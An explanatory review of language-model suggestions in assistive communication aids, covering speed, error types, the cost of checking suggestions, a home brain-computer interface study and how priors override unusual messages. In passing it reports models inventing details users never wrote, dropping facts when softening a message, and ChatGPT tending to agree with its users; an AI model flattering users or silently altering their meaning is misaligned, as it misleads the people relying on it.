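# Checking AI-suggested messages in assistive communication: errors, the cost of verification, and ways to limit harm

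## Communication aids that propose whole messages

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers methods and devices that supplement or replace speech. Some, such as manual signs and gestures, need no equipment. Others use a picture board, a letter card or a speech-generating device, which reads aloud what its user types or selects. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, a clinical guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), lists conditions that can lead people to use AAC. They range from conditions present at birth, such as cerebral palsy and intellectual disability, to stroke, brain injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away voluntary movement. Some hospital patients need AAC only while a breathing tube keeps them from speaking. ASHA quotes a 2020 estimate that about 97 million people worldwide might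 benefit from AAC. Far fewer have a powered aid. One British study estimated the need at 0.5 percent of the population, while a survey of British service providers found that about 0.016 percent had powered aids.

### Access methods and speed

A communication aid is a device or app that displays or speaks messages a person composes on it. The way the person operates it is called the access method. Touch is the simplest, but many people who need an aid cannot rely on it. Eye-gaze systems shine near-infrared light on the eye, record the reflection and the pupil with a camera, and use them to work out where on the screen the person is looking (Elsahar, Hu and colleagues, 2019, *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*). A person with one dependable movement, such as turning the head, can press a single switch. The aid highlights the rows of a grid in turn until the person presses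 the switch to choose one, then steps through the items in that row until the person presses again to choose an item.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into text, speech or computer control. In *MindChat*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built one that needs no surgery. The user looks at one of 40 keys, each flickering in its own rhythm. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's response to that rhythm, and software infers which key the user meant.

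All of this takes time. In the lecture *Telling tales*, Waller (2018), an engineer who grew up with speech affected by cerebral palsy, collected the usual communication rates from earlier studies. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of implanted devices, adds the fastest rates that research teams had reached by decoding attempted speech.

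| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Time for a seven-word sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | 125–185 | 2–3 seconds | Waller |
| Implanted speech BCI, in research | 62–78 | 5–7 seconds | *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* |
| Aid with word prediction or abbreviations | 12–18 | 23–35 seconds | Waller |
| Direct selection of each item | 8–10 | 42–53 seconds | Waller |
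| Scanning | about 2 | about 3.5 minutes | Waller |

Researchers often give the speed of most AAC users as 12 to 18 words a minute, as *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025) does. According to Waller, people reach that range only with prediction and abbreviation, so it is closer to an upper limit than an average. But individuals differ widely. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) reports that Weinberg, a full-time AAC user with only minor motor difficulties, averaged about 31 words a minute on a phone when he typed without suggestions from a language model.

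Slow replies also have social consequences. Waller notes that a pause of more than three seconds is already awkward, and partners (the people the user is talking with) tend to take a late reply as a sign that the user is less capable or has lost interest.

### From the next letter to the whole sentence

Designers have tried for decades to get more words out of each keystroke. The older method, an n-gram model, uses counts of which words follow which to guess the next word from the few before it, typically no more than four. This saves typing, but Waller puts the gain in speed at 50 percent at most, and the user has to keep scanning a list of candidates. Therapists and teachers also raised objections in the 1990s, asking researchers at Dundee whether word prediction amounted to speaking for the children who used it. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to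 predict what comes next, can use hundreds of earlier words, including the partner's last remark, to produce a complete sentence. In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) call these proposals "big swing" predictions and describe whole-utterance prediction as a long-standing "holy grail" of the field. They also point out that repairing one big mistake might take as much effort as the prediction saved. The user has more to check than with a word list, because a whole sentence can carry a claim, a tone and perhaps a promise.

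### Four jobs for a language model

A suggestion is text that a model proposes as all or part of the user's message. Models produce suggestions in four kinds of task, which differ in how much of the message the user has supplied.

One job of these aids is to continue a message the user has started. When the text so far reads "my favorite sport is", MindChat offers soccer, basketball, tennis, baseball and swimming as next words, and "My favorite sport is soccer" as a finished sentence. It can't tell from the typed words which sport the user means. Using MindChat with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ten people new to BCIs needed about 98 seconds per utterance, compared with 146 in a simulation of the same speller without assistance. But Wang and colleagues gave participants set sentences to copy, so the participants always knew the exact wording they needed. In conversation, users may know what they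 mean but not yet have words for it.

These aids can also expand initials or keywords into a full message. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of one such system, SpeakFaster, with two people with ALS. The user types the first letter of each word. For example, the user types "ishpitb" and the model proposes "I saw him play in the bedroom". Both users wrote 29 to 60 percent faster than with their usual methods. Initials constrain the model far more than an open-ended beginning does, but "I saw him play in the backyard" fits the same seven letters. If one word is wrong, the user can replace it, or spell out "bedroom" as a keyword and try again.

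Models can also correct noisy input. Someone whose gaze slips onto neighboring keys might enter "csn you cone over", which a model can restore to "can you come over". Even if a BCI reads each character correctly 95 percent of the time, a 30-character message has only about a one in five chance (0.95³⁰) of containing no errors, assuming the errors are independent.

Speech recognizers add another kind of noise because they do poorly with dysarthria, a motor disorder that blurs articulation, and often return plausible words that miss the speaker's meaning. In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the recognizer's five best guesses, with instructions to keep what the guesses had in common and rewrite the rest. After training on dysarthric speech, their most accurate model cut the word error rate from 13.63 to 11.78 percent, but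 it also introduced errors into perfect transcripts at a rate of 0.32 percent. That rate was 5.05 percent for a model trained on ordinary speech, although more than a third of the transcripts it spoiled involved expanded contractions, which don't change the meaning. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) treats this overcorrection as a known problem and tries to steer the model toward the words in which the recognizer had the lowest confidence.

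The most ambitious task for these aids is reconstructing impaired speech or writing. Aphasia is a language impairment, usually after a stroke, that can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing. A person with aphasia may produce the wrong word or a nonexistent one, so even a perfect transcript would not contain the intended message. Adikari, Alahakoon and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia*, tested GPT-4o on 1,982 utterances from 180 people. Human annotators had already marked the faulty words, which is more help than an aid would get in daily life. In one utterance, the annotators took the speaker to mean "I read paragraph" and "I can make sentence". The model wrote "I read books and then I can make notes", which is better English but overstates the speaker's claim, because reading books after a stroke is a greater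 achievement than reading a paragraph.

### What makes a suggestion wrong

A suggested message can fail on fidelity, by not matching what the speaker meant, or on truth, by not matching the facts. It can meet either standard and still fail the other.

Weinberg's case is a failure of fidelity alone. He used a version of GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, that his team had trained on seven months of his own messages. While he was introducing himself to someone in an academic setting, the model brought up his religious background. The information may have been accurate, but he didn't want to mention it. A failure of truth alone would occur if a user wanted to tell a friend that the clinic opens at nine, wrongly believing that it does, and the aid produced "the clinic opens at nine." The message would be what the user meant to say, but it would be false because the clinic opens at ten. If the model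 silently changed nine to ten, the sentence would be true but would no longer be what the user was trying to say.

For a person's own messages, then, fidelity has to come first. People are entitled to be mistaken, to exaggerate and to joke. Truth matters more where the user leaves a question of fact to the model. Weinberg once typed "knish is..." for a colleague who had never heard of the dish, and the model went on with "a Jewish food that's basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes". He knew what a knish was and could see that the definition was right. A user who did not know would have been passing on the model's word as their own. (Descriptions and captions are different again, since they answer to a picture or a soundtrack and not to anybody's intention.)

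A hallucination is fluent model output that the user's input, the source material or the facts do not support. Intent drift is a change in meaning between the message the user intended and the message the model produced. One suggestion can involve both. For example, Adikari and colleagues list "I don't feel good" becoming "I feel good" as a possible misinterpretation. This misstates what the speaker meant and, if the speaker is ill, is also factually wrong.

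Whether a message matches what the user intended is harder to judge than these examples suggest, because intentions can change as the user writes. While describing a piece of research, Weinberg accepted the suggested ending "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". It was accurate and he found it helpful, but he reports that he had not at first intended to say it. It would be odd to call this an error, since he read the words, agreed with them and adopted them as his own. But accepting a suggestion makes it the user's own message only if the user has understood what it means.

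### Why overconfidence is hard to see

A model is overconfident when the certainty stated or implied in its output exceeds how often it is right. Calibration is how closely the two match. *Towards Predictive Communication* (Carìa, 2025), a review of language models in BCIs, lists it among the standard things to measure. Users of an aid usually see only the proposed sentence, without any such measure.

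A proposed sentence looks much the same whether or not the model had good grounds for it. In the work that led up to SpeakFaster, the exact phrase the user wanted was among the model's five proposals in 48 to 77 percent of cases. In the other 23 to 52 percent, all five were wrong, at least in wording, and wrong proposals can be just as grammatical as right ones. Some errors are obvious. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), which catalogs the mistakes models make when they correct transcripts of ordinary speech, includes blank outputs and a line that ends in "two two two two". It also includes text that the model has extended, where nothing looks wrong to the reader.

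A synthetic voice removes further signs of error. A person who is unsure of a word slows down or trails off, and the listener notices. Speech software can say a doubtful word as fluently as any other. In *Re-Sonance*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chained a speech recognizer, a language model and a voice generator to re-voice dysarthric Mandarin, and asked 20 listeners to rate the result. For three speakers with severe dysarthria, naturalness scored 4.36 out of 5, but semantic association, the measure of agreement with what the speaker meant, was 6.1 percent. Those listeners had some warning, since they scored intelligibility at only 1.24. The results for the four speakers with moderate dysarthria are more worrying. Their output scored 4.55 for intelligibility, 4.70 for naturalness and 88.6 percent for semantic association, so most of it was right, but the errors came in the same clear, natural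 voice. With so few speakers, the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is what one would expect when the same voice reads out good and bad guesses.

### When the user cannot simply retype

These errors would matter little if the user could catch and fix them. Most people who write with automatic completion glance at a bad suggestion and type over it. Weinberg could do this too, and in three months he accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages. Weinberg and colleagues limit their conclusions to literate users without cognitive impairments who can check a suggestion by eye.

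Many AAC users cannot easily find and fix an error in a suggested message. For someone who scans with a switch, retyping a seven-word sentence takes more than three minutes. Carìa reports that one older BCI speller needed 1.67 minutes for a single word with word prediction and 3.47 without. Constant correction is also tiring, a problem that *SocializeChat* (2025) raises for older people with motor impairments. Some users may not read well enough to find the error. Waller cites a report that up to 90 percent of people with complex communication needs from birth struggle to acquire functional literacy. Hearing the sentence read aloud may not help a person with aphasia, who may have trouble understanding speech as well as print.

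The partner hears the message as the user's own. Sometimes the voice also resembles the user's, because people who expect to lose their speech can record themselves so that software can build a synthetic version of their voice. A patient whose "I don't feel good" came out as "I feel good" has to notice the mistake and then compose a second message to correct it, and by then the nurse may have left the room.

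## Working out what a user can check and what it costs

A user has to complete several steps, in order, to stop a wrong suggestion. Suppose someone means to say "Ask Dad to come after lunch" and the aid proposes "Ask Dad to come for lunch". The user has to see or hear the suggestion, understand it, and compare it with what they meant closely enough to notice that "for" has replaced "after". They then have to reject or repair the sentence, using their access method, before the conversation moves on. Stephanie Valencia, who leads research on these aids at the University of Maryland, describes a "window of opportunity" during which a comment is still relevant in Disability Scoop's *App Jokes, Speaks For People With Disabilities* (2025). She says an AAC user's delay can last a minute, and by then the others are talking about something else.

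Checking cost is the time and effort that all these steps take. Difficulty with any one step can let an error through, even if the others are easy. Someone who reads fluently and knows what they meant may still leave "for lunch" uncorrected if fixing it takes two minutes. A fast typist could fix it at once, but only after noticing it. *Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* (2026) makes the related point that a person who has a message available still needs to understand or select it, and that the difficulties vary widely between people with motor, language and developmental conditions.

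### When a suggestion saves time

As an illustration, suppose a user types 10 words a minute, so an 8-word message takes 48 seconds. An aid proposes the whole message before the user starts typing, the user takes *c* seconds to check it, and if it is wrong, the user types the message from scratch. If a proportion *p* of suggestions are right, the average message takes *c* + (1 − *p*) × 48 seconds, so suggestions save time only when *p* is greater than *c*/48. For a user who checks in 4 seconds, more than about 8 percent of suggestions must be right, and for a user who needs 40 seconds, more than about 83 percent. The same model could therefore speed up one person and slow down another.

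So far we have assumed that the user catches every error. If 20 percent of suggestions are wrong, a user who catches 95 percent of the errors voices 1 wrong message in 100, and a user who catches half voices 10 in 100. For the table, we assume that users type without mistakes and never reject a good suggestion.

| Time to check | Errors caught | Average time per message | Wrong messages voiced per 100 |
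|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 48 seconds | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 95 percent | 13 seconds | 1 |
| 4 seconds | 50 percent | 9 seconds | 10 |
| 40 seconds | 95 percent | 49 seconds | 1 |
| 40 seconds | 50 percent | 45 seconds | 10 |

The less careful user is faster in both pairs because they skip 48 seconds of retyping for each error they miss. In a trial that reported only words per minute, the third row would rank first.

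Retyping is the slowest way to fix a wrong suggestion. If the user can repair any wrong suggestion in 12 seconds, the slow checker's threshold falls from 83 to 33 percent, and the fast checker saves time even with a model that is always wrong. Sometimes it is quickest to leave the error. If the aid writes "Ask Dad to come after the lunch", the partner will understand, and spending 12 seconds deleting "the" would gain the user very little. Where a misunderstanding is possible and would require another 48-second message, leaving the error still takes less time on average than fixing it, as long as the partner is misled less than one time in four. But that rule is based only on time, so it would be a bad guide for a sentence about the dose of a medicine. Some people will also want to fix a harmless slip because of how it makes them sound. Frisch and colleagues likewise note that exact wording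 matters to users in some situations, while in others the gist is enough.

Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson (2025), writing about disabled and non-disabled typists, treat it as known that word prediction and sentence recall often save less than they could. The time and effort of checking suggestions is one likely reason, since a count of keystrokes saved leaves it out.

Some of the time users spend checking goes to suggestions they can't use. *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of language models in which 12 AAC users tried live suggestions for extending short replies, answering biographical questions and asking for help. To extend a short reply, the user entered a single word and the prototype built a reply around it, according to the University of Maryland's *How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People With Disabilities*. Participants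 usually found the suggestions very or extremely useful, but occasionally all four were poor. When that happens, the user has read four phrases and still has to write the whole message. At 4 seconds a phrase, the 48-second message in the example would take 64 seconds.

The participants also wanted phrases that matched their own style. If a reply has the right content but the wrong tone, the user must either edit it or sound like someone else. Participants believed that the suggestions could save time and effort, but we can't infer from this how long they spent editing and rejecting them. Valencia and colleagues do identify a change in the user's work, from typing their own phrases to prompting a model and selecting from its suggestions.

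Rejecting a suggestion can take almost no effort. In Weinberg and colleagues' app, the suggestion disappeared at the next keystroke. But a switch user may have to make a selection to dismiss it, with as much effort as any other selection. Frisch and colleagues give the example of Nomon, a single-switch system in which a person may have to press several times before the software has enough evidence to select one word or character.

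### A man who could judge every sentence

The fullest record of checking in daily life comes from a man whose reading and judgment were intact. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes T15, who has ALS, paralysis and severe dysarthria and joined the trial in 2023 at age 45. Surgeons placed four small arrays of electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates which speech sounds he is attempting, and language models turn those estimates into words. The last of these models, a 2022 large language model called OPT, re-ranks the most likely sentences.

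Over about 19 months, T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with 6.3 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse. The words appeared on a screen as he spoke. After each sentence, he could correct the text before rating it. The researchers had asked him to be strict, so even "cat" in place of "cats" kept a sentence from being rated correct.

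He rated 53.3 percent of the system's sentences as completely right and corrected another 12.9 percent. He marked 26.1 percent as mostly correct, which seems to include sentences with a single wrong word, and the remaining 7.7 percent were incorrect. But when he read prompted sentences aloud in copying tests, the system got more than 99 percent of the words right.

Much of the gap arises because the copying score counts words, while the home score counts whole sentences, which averaged almost 11 words. If errors fall independently, a system that gets 99 percent of words right will produce a flawless 11-word sentence about 90 percent of the time. T15 also switched from voicing the words to mouthing them silently, which was faster and which he found less effortful. In copying tests, silent speech was 96.5 percent accurate, and at that rate about 68 percent of 11-word sentences would be flawless.

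That leaves about 15 percentage points to explain. Card and colleagues found that accuracy varied with fatigue, speaking rate, sentence length and topic. T15 often ran several sentences together, which gave each utterance more chances to contain an error. The home figures also cover periods affected by older software and a calibration bug that the team fixed more than a year after the surgery, whereas the last three copying sessions used an improved decoder. In answers published with *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, T15 said that the decoder did worse on sentences of three words or fewer because they gave it little context. He thought most of the completely incorrect sentences came from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". If so, the 7.7 percent may include several attempts at the same difficult message.

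A copying test also gives researchers a correct answer to compare with the output. At home, only T15 knew what he had meant, so the figures depend on his ratings. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button for fewer than 1 percent of sentences, but the researchers had no independent way to check.

T15 could see the errors, but repairing them was slow. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) reports that at first he had to say the entire sentence again, which proved impractical. The team then built three successive versions of a correction screen. Across these versions, his average correction time rose from 19 seconds to 34 and then 62, while the share of sentences he marked fully correct afterwards went from 40 percent to 41 and then 59. Choosing a whole alternative sentence took 18 seconds on average and replacing individual words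 took 46, although the sentences he repaired word by word were twice as long. At his usual speed, he says an 11-word sentence in about 12 seconds, so a 62-second repair takes roughly five times as long.

T15 usually tried to repair a sentence if it had one mistake, and he skipped sentences that the decoder had garbled too badly to fix. In the 23,566 sentences that he corrected, he changed about four words for every three sentences. A few times a week he turned the rating step off, either because his chair was too far from the eye tracker or because he needed to talk very quickly in an emergency. He wrote that he had been checking every one-mistake sentence since the researchers, who used the sentences he confirmed to train the decoder, told him how important it was. His answers suggest that the study made him more diligent, so a user whom nobody asks for corrections would probably make fewer.

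The man could read every sentence and knew which ones were wrong, yet he left errors in about a third of all his sentences. In conversation that is often sensible. Peracha and colleagues note that a sentence need not be fully correct to get the message across, though he might want a perfect one in a written report. But he counted a sentence as "mostly correct" if about two thirds of its words were right, and such a sentence can still mislead the listener. For example, he put "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" in this category. Anyone who saw the screen could also see his rating, but a partner who heard only the synthetic voice would have had to guess which words to doubt.

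His ratings also make his record unusually easy to interpret. In most aids, a log would show only that the user had sent a sentence without editing it, not whether the user had missed an error or had noticed and tolerated it. Card and colleagues caution that their results come from one participant and may not carry over to others. That caution matters a great deal for checking, because many AAC users have trouble well before they reach the repair screen.

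### When reading takes the effort

Dyslexia makes it harder to recognize words, read fluently and spell, so choosing among several versions of a sentence can be difficult. Goodman, Buehler and colleagues (2022), in *LaMPost*, gave 19 adults with dyslexia an email editor built on LaMDA, a Google language model. In 75-minute sessions, participants could ask it to rewrite a passage, suggest changes or outline the main ideas. For each rewrite, the model produced 15 versions, and the editor displayed all but the duplicates. The designers offered this many so that the writer would keep control of the final wording.

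Many participants found choosing a burden. Twelve complained about the number of options, and most wanted far fewer, typically three to five. Even at an illustrative 4 seconds each, 15 versions would take a minute to read. One participant said of sifting through the options, "I need to put in a lot of focus". Another had to look up the spelling of "formal" on his phone before he could ask for a formal version.

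Some rewrites contained invented details. One participant found "that nice patio you were telling me about" in a message that had never mentioned a patio. He deleted it, but wondered whether he would catch the next one. The model proposed "I've also posted on local Facebook" to someone who would never use Facebook. A suggested subject line announced an invitation, but the email was meant to tell the recipient that there wouldn't be one. The participants caught these errors, but the study did not measure how many others they missed.

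The outline gave participants a different kind of check, on their own writing. One participant valued it as independent evidence that he was making his intended points. But the outline could also lose meaning. In one case, it gave "We have a video" as the summary of a paragraph in which a participant thanked his collaborators and shared a draft.

Participants still liked the rewriting tool, rating its usefulness at 5.26 out of 7 on average. Eight thought the editor would save them time overall, while five thought it might make emails take longer. Goodman and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2022 did not yet meet the needs of writers with dyslexia. More recent models should invent fewer details, but they do not help users read the suggestions any faster.

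Aphasia can disrupt more of the sequence. A person may know what they mean and still fail to understand the proposed sentence. To catch the change from "paragraph" to "books" that Adikari and colleagues reported, the speaker has to notice that one plausible noun has replaced another, and confusing related words may be part of the impairment. Correcting the error is harder still. The speaker can perhaps reject the sentence with a single press or a shake of the head, but replacing "books" means finding "paragraph", and trouble finding words was the reason for using the model. Tests with such users should therefore measure the effort of rejecting a suggestion separately from the effort of correcting it.

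### When there is no finished message to compare

Some users work with pictures or graphic symbols, often because they do not yet read or cannot read well. Suppose a child selects the symbols for "dog" and "park", and a model proposes "I want to take the dog to the park". The child may have meant that there was a dog at the park. Reading the sentence aloud lets the child hear it, but the child still has to understand its grammar to know that it is a request.

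The child may also have no exact message in mind. In *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) explain that children who are learning language through an aid need more time within a conversation, even when they know what they want to say. They also need more time over weeks and months, with more experiences and chances to work out what they think, especially when forming opinions. If a suggestion arrives before the child has formed a view, the child has nothing to compare it with. The child may nod at "I liked the film because it was funny" because it sounds reasonable, or because an adult seems pleased with it.

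Whether a user can check a message therefore depends on its content as well as the user's ability. The same child may be able to check "I want a drink" reliably, because they can compare the sentence with how thirsty they feel. Adults who use symbols may know exactly what they want to say and need only a suggestion in a form they can understand. Griffiths and colleagues also point out that users reply in one or two words to compensate for slow aids, and use gesture, speech and facial expression alongside the device. If a model expands a one-word reply into a paragraph, the user has to check far more than they chose to say.

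### The same user, later in the day

Fatigue can move a person to a different row of the cost table within hours. Eye tracking and BCIs require constant attention and allow few breaks, as Frisch and colleagues note, and correcting errors can take up most of a user's time. They suggest that people may accept longer predictions more readily as they tire, and that an aid could then offer more of them. This would reduce the number of selections but give users more text to check when they are least able to check it. A catch rate of 95 percent in the morning might be much lower by evening.

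That drop is conjecture. Card and colleagues did not assess fatigue systematically, and the effect they found was on the accuracy of the decoder's output, not on T15's ability to spot mistakes. His switch to silent speech does show that a person may accept more errors to save effort. In the copying tests, it raised the word error rate from less than 1 percent to 3.5 percent. A clinician who tests an aid only in a short session with a rested user may see the user's checking at its best.

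### Asking a model how a message will sound

Some autistic people can read and edit a suggestion without difficulty but are unsure how its recipient will take it. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,984 social media posts from 2023 to 2025 by people who identified themselves as autistic. Some used ChatGPT to soften blunt drafts, and others pasted in messages they had received to ask what the sender meant. One user wanted to tell a colleague that they had already asked three times in a week and that their own end users were furious. ChatGPT produced a calm note asking the colleague to take the lead on the problem. The lines the user quoted from it mention neither the three requests nor the anger.

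The user can check whether those facts are missing, but they asked the model for help because they could not judge alone whether the colleague would find the new version polite, cold or evasive. One LaMPost participant had the same difficulty with tone, saying that professional, casual and romantic versions of a statement would look exactly the same to him, so "I'm going to accept whatever you're offering me."

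Asking the model whether its own wording sounds right may not help much. Posters complained that ChatGPT tended to agree with them, although their examples were mostly about self-diagnosis, not the tone of messages. A person who knows the recipient would be a better judge, but several posters had turned to ChatGPT to avoid burdening the people around them. The posts can't be used to estimate how common any of this is, because people choose what to publish and the posts span three years and many versions of ChatGPT.

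Regular use of the model can also leave users without a draft of their own to check the suggestion against. When the softened version gets a good response, the user never learns how the recipient would have responded to the original. One poster described relying on ChatGPT more and more because it worked, until they could not send an email without having it "tell me what to say".

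## How a model comes to say what the user did not mean

The user might have meant any of several messages when a word is blurred or letters are mistyped, so a communication aid chooses among them partly by how often people say each one. It can therefore produce a fluent but wrong message even when it works as designed.

### When a common message beats the right one

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two considerations:

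P(message | input) = P(input | message) × P(message) / P(input)

The left side, P(message | input), is the probability that the user meant a particular message, given the input the aid received. The likelihood, P(input | message), is the probability of that input if the user meant that message. The prior, P(message), is the probability of the message before any input arrives, and a language model supplies it. P(input) is the same for every candidate message and doesn't affect their ranking, so the aid picks the message with the largest P(input | message) × P(message).

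Suppose a woman with slurred speech asks her phone to "call Maud", her neighbor. The sound she makes has a probability of 0.6 if she means Maud and 0.1 if she means Mom, so the input favors Maud 6 to 1. But in the messages the model learned from, people who say "call" go on to say "Mom" 60 percent of the time and "Maud" 5 percent, which favors Mom 12 to 1. (The other 35 percent are names that sound nothing like either.)

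| Message | Likelihood | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call Maud | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Call Mom | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

"Call Mom" wins 2 to 1, although her pronunciation pointed clearly to Maud.

If the prior describes the aid's users accurately, two thirds of the people who make this sound do want their mother, so an aid that always chose "Mom" would be right more often than one that always chose "Maud". But this user gets the wrong person every time she asks for Maud this way. A model can therefore do well on average and still repeatedly fail people who say things that others rarely say.

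Saying the word again can help. If a second, independent attempt fits "Maud" just as well, the combined evidence from the input favors "Maud" by 36 to 1, and the overall odds become 3 to 1 in favor of "Maud". Repetition helps only if the aid combines the attempts, and it helps less if her speech blurs the word the same way each time.

Some brain-computer interfaces do this calculation more or less explicitly. Card and colleagues describe T15's system, which updates its estimates of the speech sounds every 80 milliseconds and searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the most likely sequence. In *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, He, Siok and Wang (2026) note that language models reduce errors in such systems but raise the question of "who said what".

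A chatbot told to correct a sentence generates a likely correction directly, without computing the two factors separately. Its training text contains plenty of evidence about what people write but almost none about how a particular user's fingers slip or speech sounds, so it usually estimates the prior much better than the likelihood.

### Why poor input gives the model more control

Suppose a user's sister usually visits at 7, but today the user wants her to come later and types "come at 8". In past messages, 7 was 12 times as common as 8. For simplicity, assume that a typing error always lands on one of the two neighboring digits, with equal chance. The table shows the results when the aid assumes different error rates.

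| Error rate per key | Odds for 8 from the input | Winner once the prior counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 38 to 1 | 8, by about 3 to 1 |
| 20 percent | 8 to 1 | 7, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 40 percent | 3 to 1 | 7, by 4 to 1 |

In every row the user pressed 8 and the aid registered 8. Above an error rate of about 14 percent, the aid overrides a correct keystroke, because a press of 8 is no longer strong enough evidence that the user meant 8. A person with an unsteady hand therefore has to give the aid more evidence than a steady typist does to get the same unusual message through.

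Input can also be too sparse to separate the candidates. In SpeakFaster, for example, the same initials fit a sentence about a bedroom and one about a backyard, so the model can choose between them only by using its prior. When a model continues a sentence past where the user stopped, it has no input for the new words.

### Negation, names, numbers and unusual wishes

Negation is vulnerable to error because a small change in the input can reverse the meaning. "I can eat nuts" and "I can't eat nuts" differ by one short sound in speech, or by an apostrophe and a letter in text. The input may barely distinguish them, though the wrong one could put a user with a nut allergy in hospital.

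A model trained on general text may have seen a grandson's name rarely or never, so it can favor a more familiar name or an ordinary word instead. With numbers, what the model has learned about language often doesn't help it choose the right one. It can use context to work out that someone asked for a blanket and not a banquet, but "fifteen milligrams" and "fifty milligrams" both make good sentences, so a misheard dose can look normal.

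Unusual wishes are the most general case, since an unusual message has a low prior by definition. If someone wants the window open in January, the model's prior favours a request to shut it, because that is the more common message in winter. A partner is also least likely to guess an unusual message, so the user has the most to lose when the aid replaces it.

Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that the details of a request are harder to recover from a faulty transcript than its gist. They ran transcripts of dysarthric speech, each with at least one recognition error, through software that interprets spoken requests. The software identified the right kind of request 82.5 percent of the time before correction and 85.5 percent after correction by their most accurate model. It scored only 52.2 out of 100 on the specifics of the request before correction and 57.9 after. The benchmark answers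 came from the same software reading the correct transcripts, so they include its own mistakes, but the gap is large.

### What correction does to dysarthric speech

Studies of read speech can test the mechanism directly, because the researchers know what the speaker was supposed to say. In one recording from *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, the speaker said "cub bear teased his papa" and the recognizer got every word right, with a confidence of 0.99 for "teased". A language model then changed "teased" to "asked". That model's training data contained forms of "ask" 424 times and forms of "tease" 7 times.

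The team trained a version of Llama 3.1 (2024) on 130,000 pairs of recognizer output and correct transcript from people with Parkinson's disease. They compared correction from the recognizer's output alone with correction that also used the recognizer's confidence in each word. The table gives the percentage of words wrong.

| Test speech | No correction | Plain correction | Correction with confidence scores |
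|---|---|---|---|
| Material that many participants read | 15.64 | 4.69 | 4.95 |
| Participants' own commands and spontaneous speech | 9.94 | 10.56 | 9.48 |
| Speakers from another collection, TORGO | 10.83 | 20.01 | 10.58 |

Plain correction removed more than two thirds of the errors from the shared material, but it slightly increased errors on people's own speech and nearly doubled them on TORGO. The most likely explanation is that speakers in the training data had read many of the same sentences as those in the first test, so the model's prior fitted that test extremely well. People who use an aid mostly compose new messages, so the second row is the better guide for them. With confidence scores, correction no longer raised the error rate on people's own speech, but it improved on the uncorrected transcripts by less than half a percentage point. The guided model improved 24.3 percent of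 the participants' own utterances with below-average confidence and made 12.0 percent of them worse.

Training on the right kind of speech helps. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-7B improved the word error rate only after training on about 31,000 examples. Without that training, it left the rate almost unchanged, at 13.66 percent, even when instructed not to invent names or numbers. From such examples, a model can learn how this recognizer tends to garble this kind of speech, which improves its estimate of the likelihood.

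Their results also show that word error rate can be misleading, because a correction can get more words wrong yet keep more of the meaning. A model trained to correct transcripts of ordinary speech raised the word error rate on faulty dysarthric transcripts from 21.98 to 24.25 percent, but its score on a test of whether the corrected sentence logically implied the original rose from 55.6 to 59.9.

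Correction mostly fails for severe dysarthria, as expected from the mechanism, because the input contains few reliable words for the model to build on. In tests on Mandarin speakers, Wu and colleagues cut the word error rate from 21.58 to 13.74 percent for mild dysarthria and from 23.70 to 17.88 percent for moderate dysarthria, but the rate rose slightly for severe dysarthria, from 83.77 to 84.40 percent.

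Models that work from audio have not yet reliably done better, although in principle they could, because they have more information than a bad transcript provides. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on 732 utterances by eight speakers. The leading services got only 1 to 2 percent of words wrong for mild dysarthria, but every service got more than 51 percent wrong for severe dysarthria. Models that combined audio with a large language model had no advantage on severe dysarthria. GPT-4o, from 2024, sometimes switched to another language, and telling it to transcribe word for word lowered its error rate on severely dysarthric speech from 60.1 to 52.9 percent. The same kind of instruction sometimes made Gemini models worse.

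Extra information about the speaker can also introduce errors. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that some models produced repetitions of their own when given a clinical profile describing the speaker's repetitions. Others paraphrased instead of transcribing, or switched to German or Chinese when the speech was badly distorted. However, when Audio Flamingo 3 was given only the diagnosis, the share of its outputs with more errors than there were words to transcribe fell from 27.9 to 2.9 percent, mainly because it stopped adding preambles.

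### Training that rewards a guess

When there is little evidence of what the user meant, an aid could leave the input unchanged or ask. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common ways of training and testing models discourage this.

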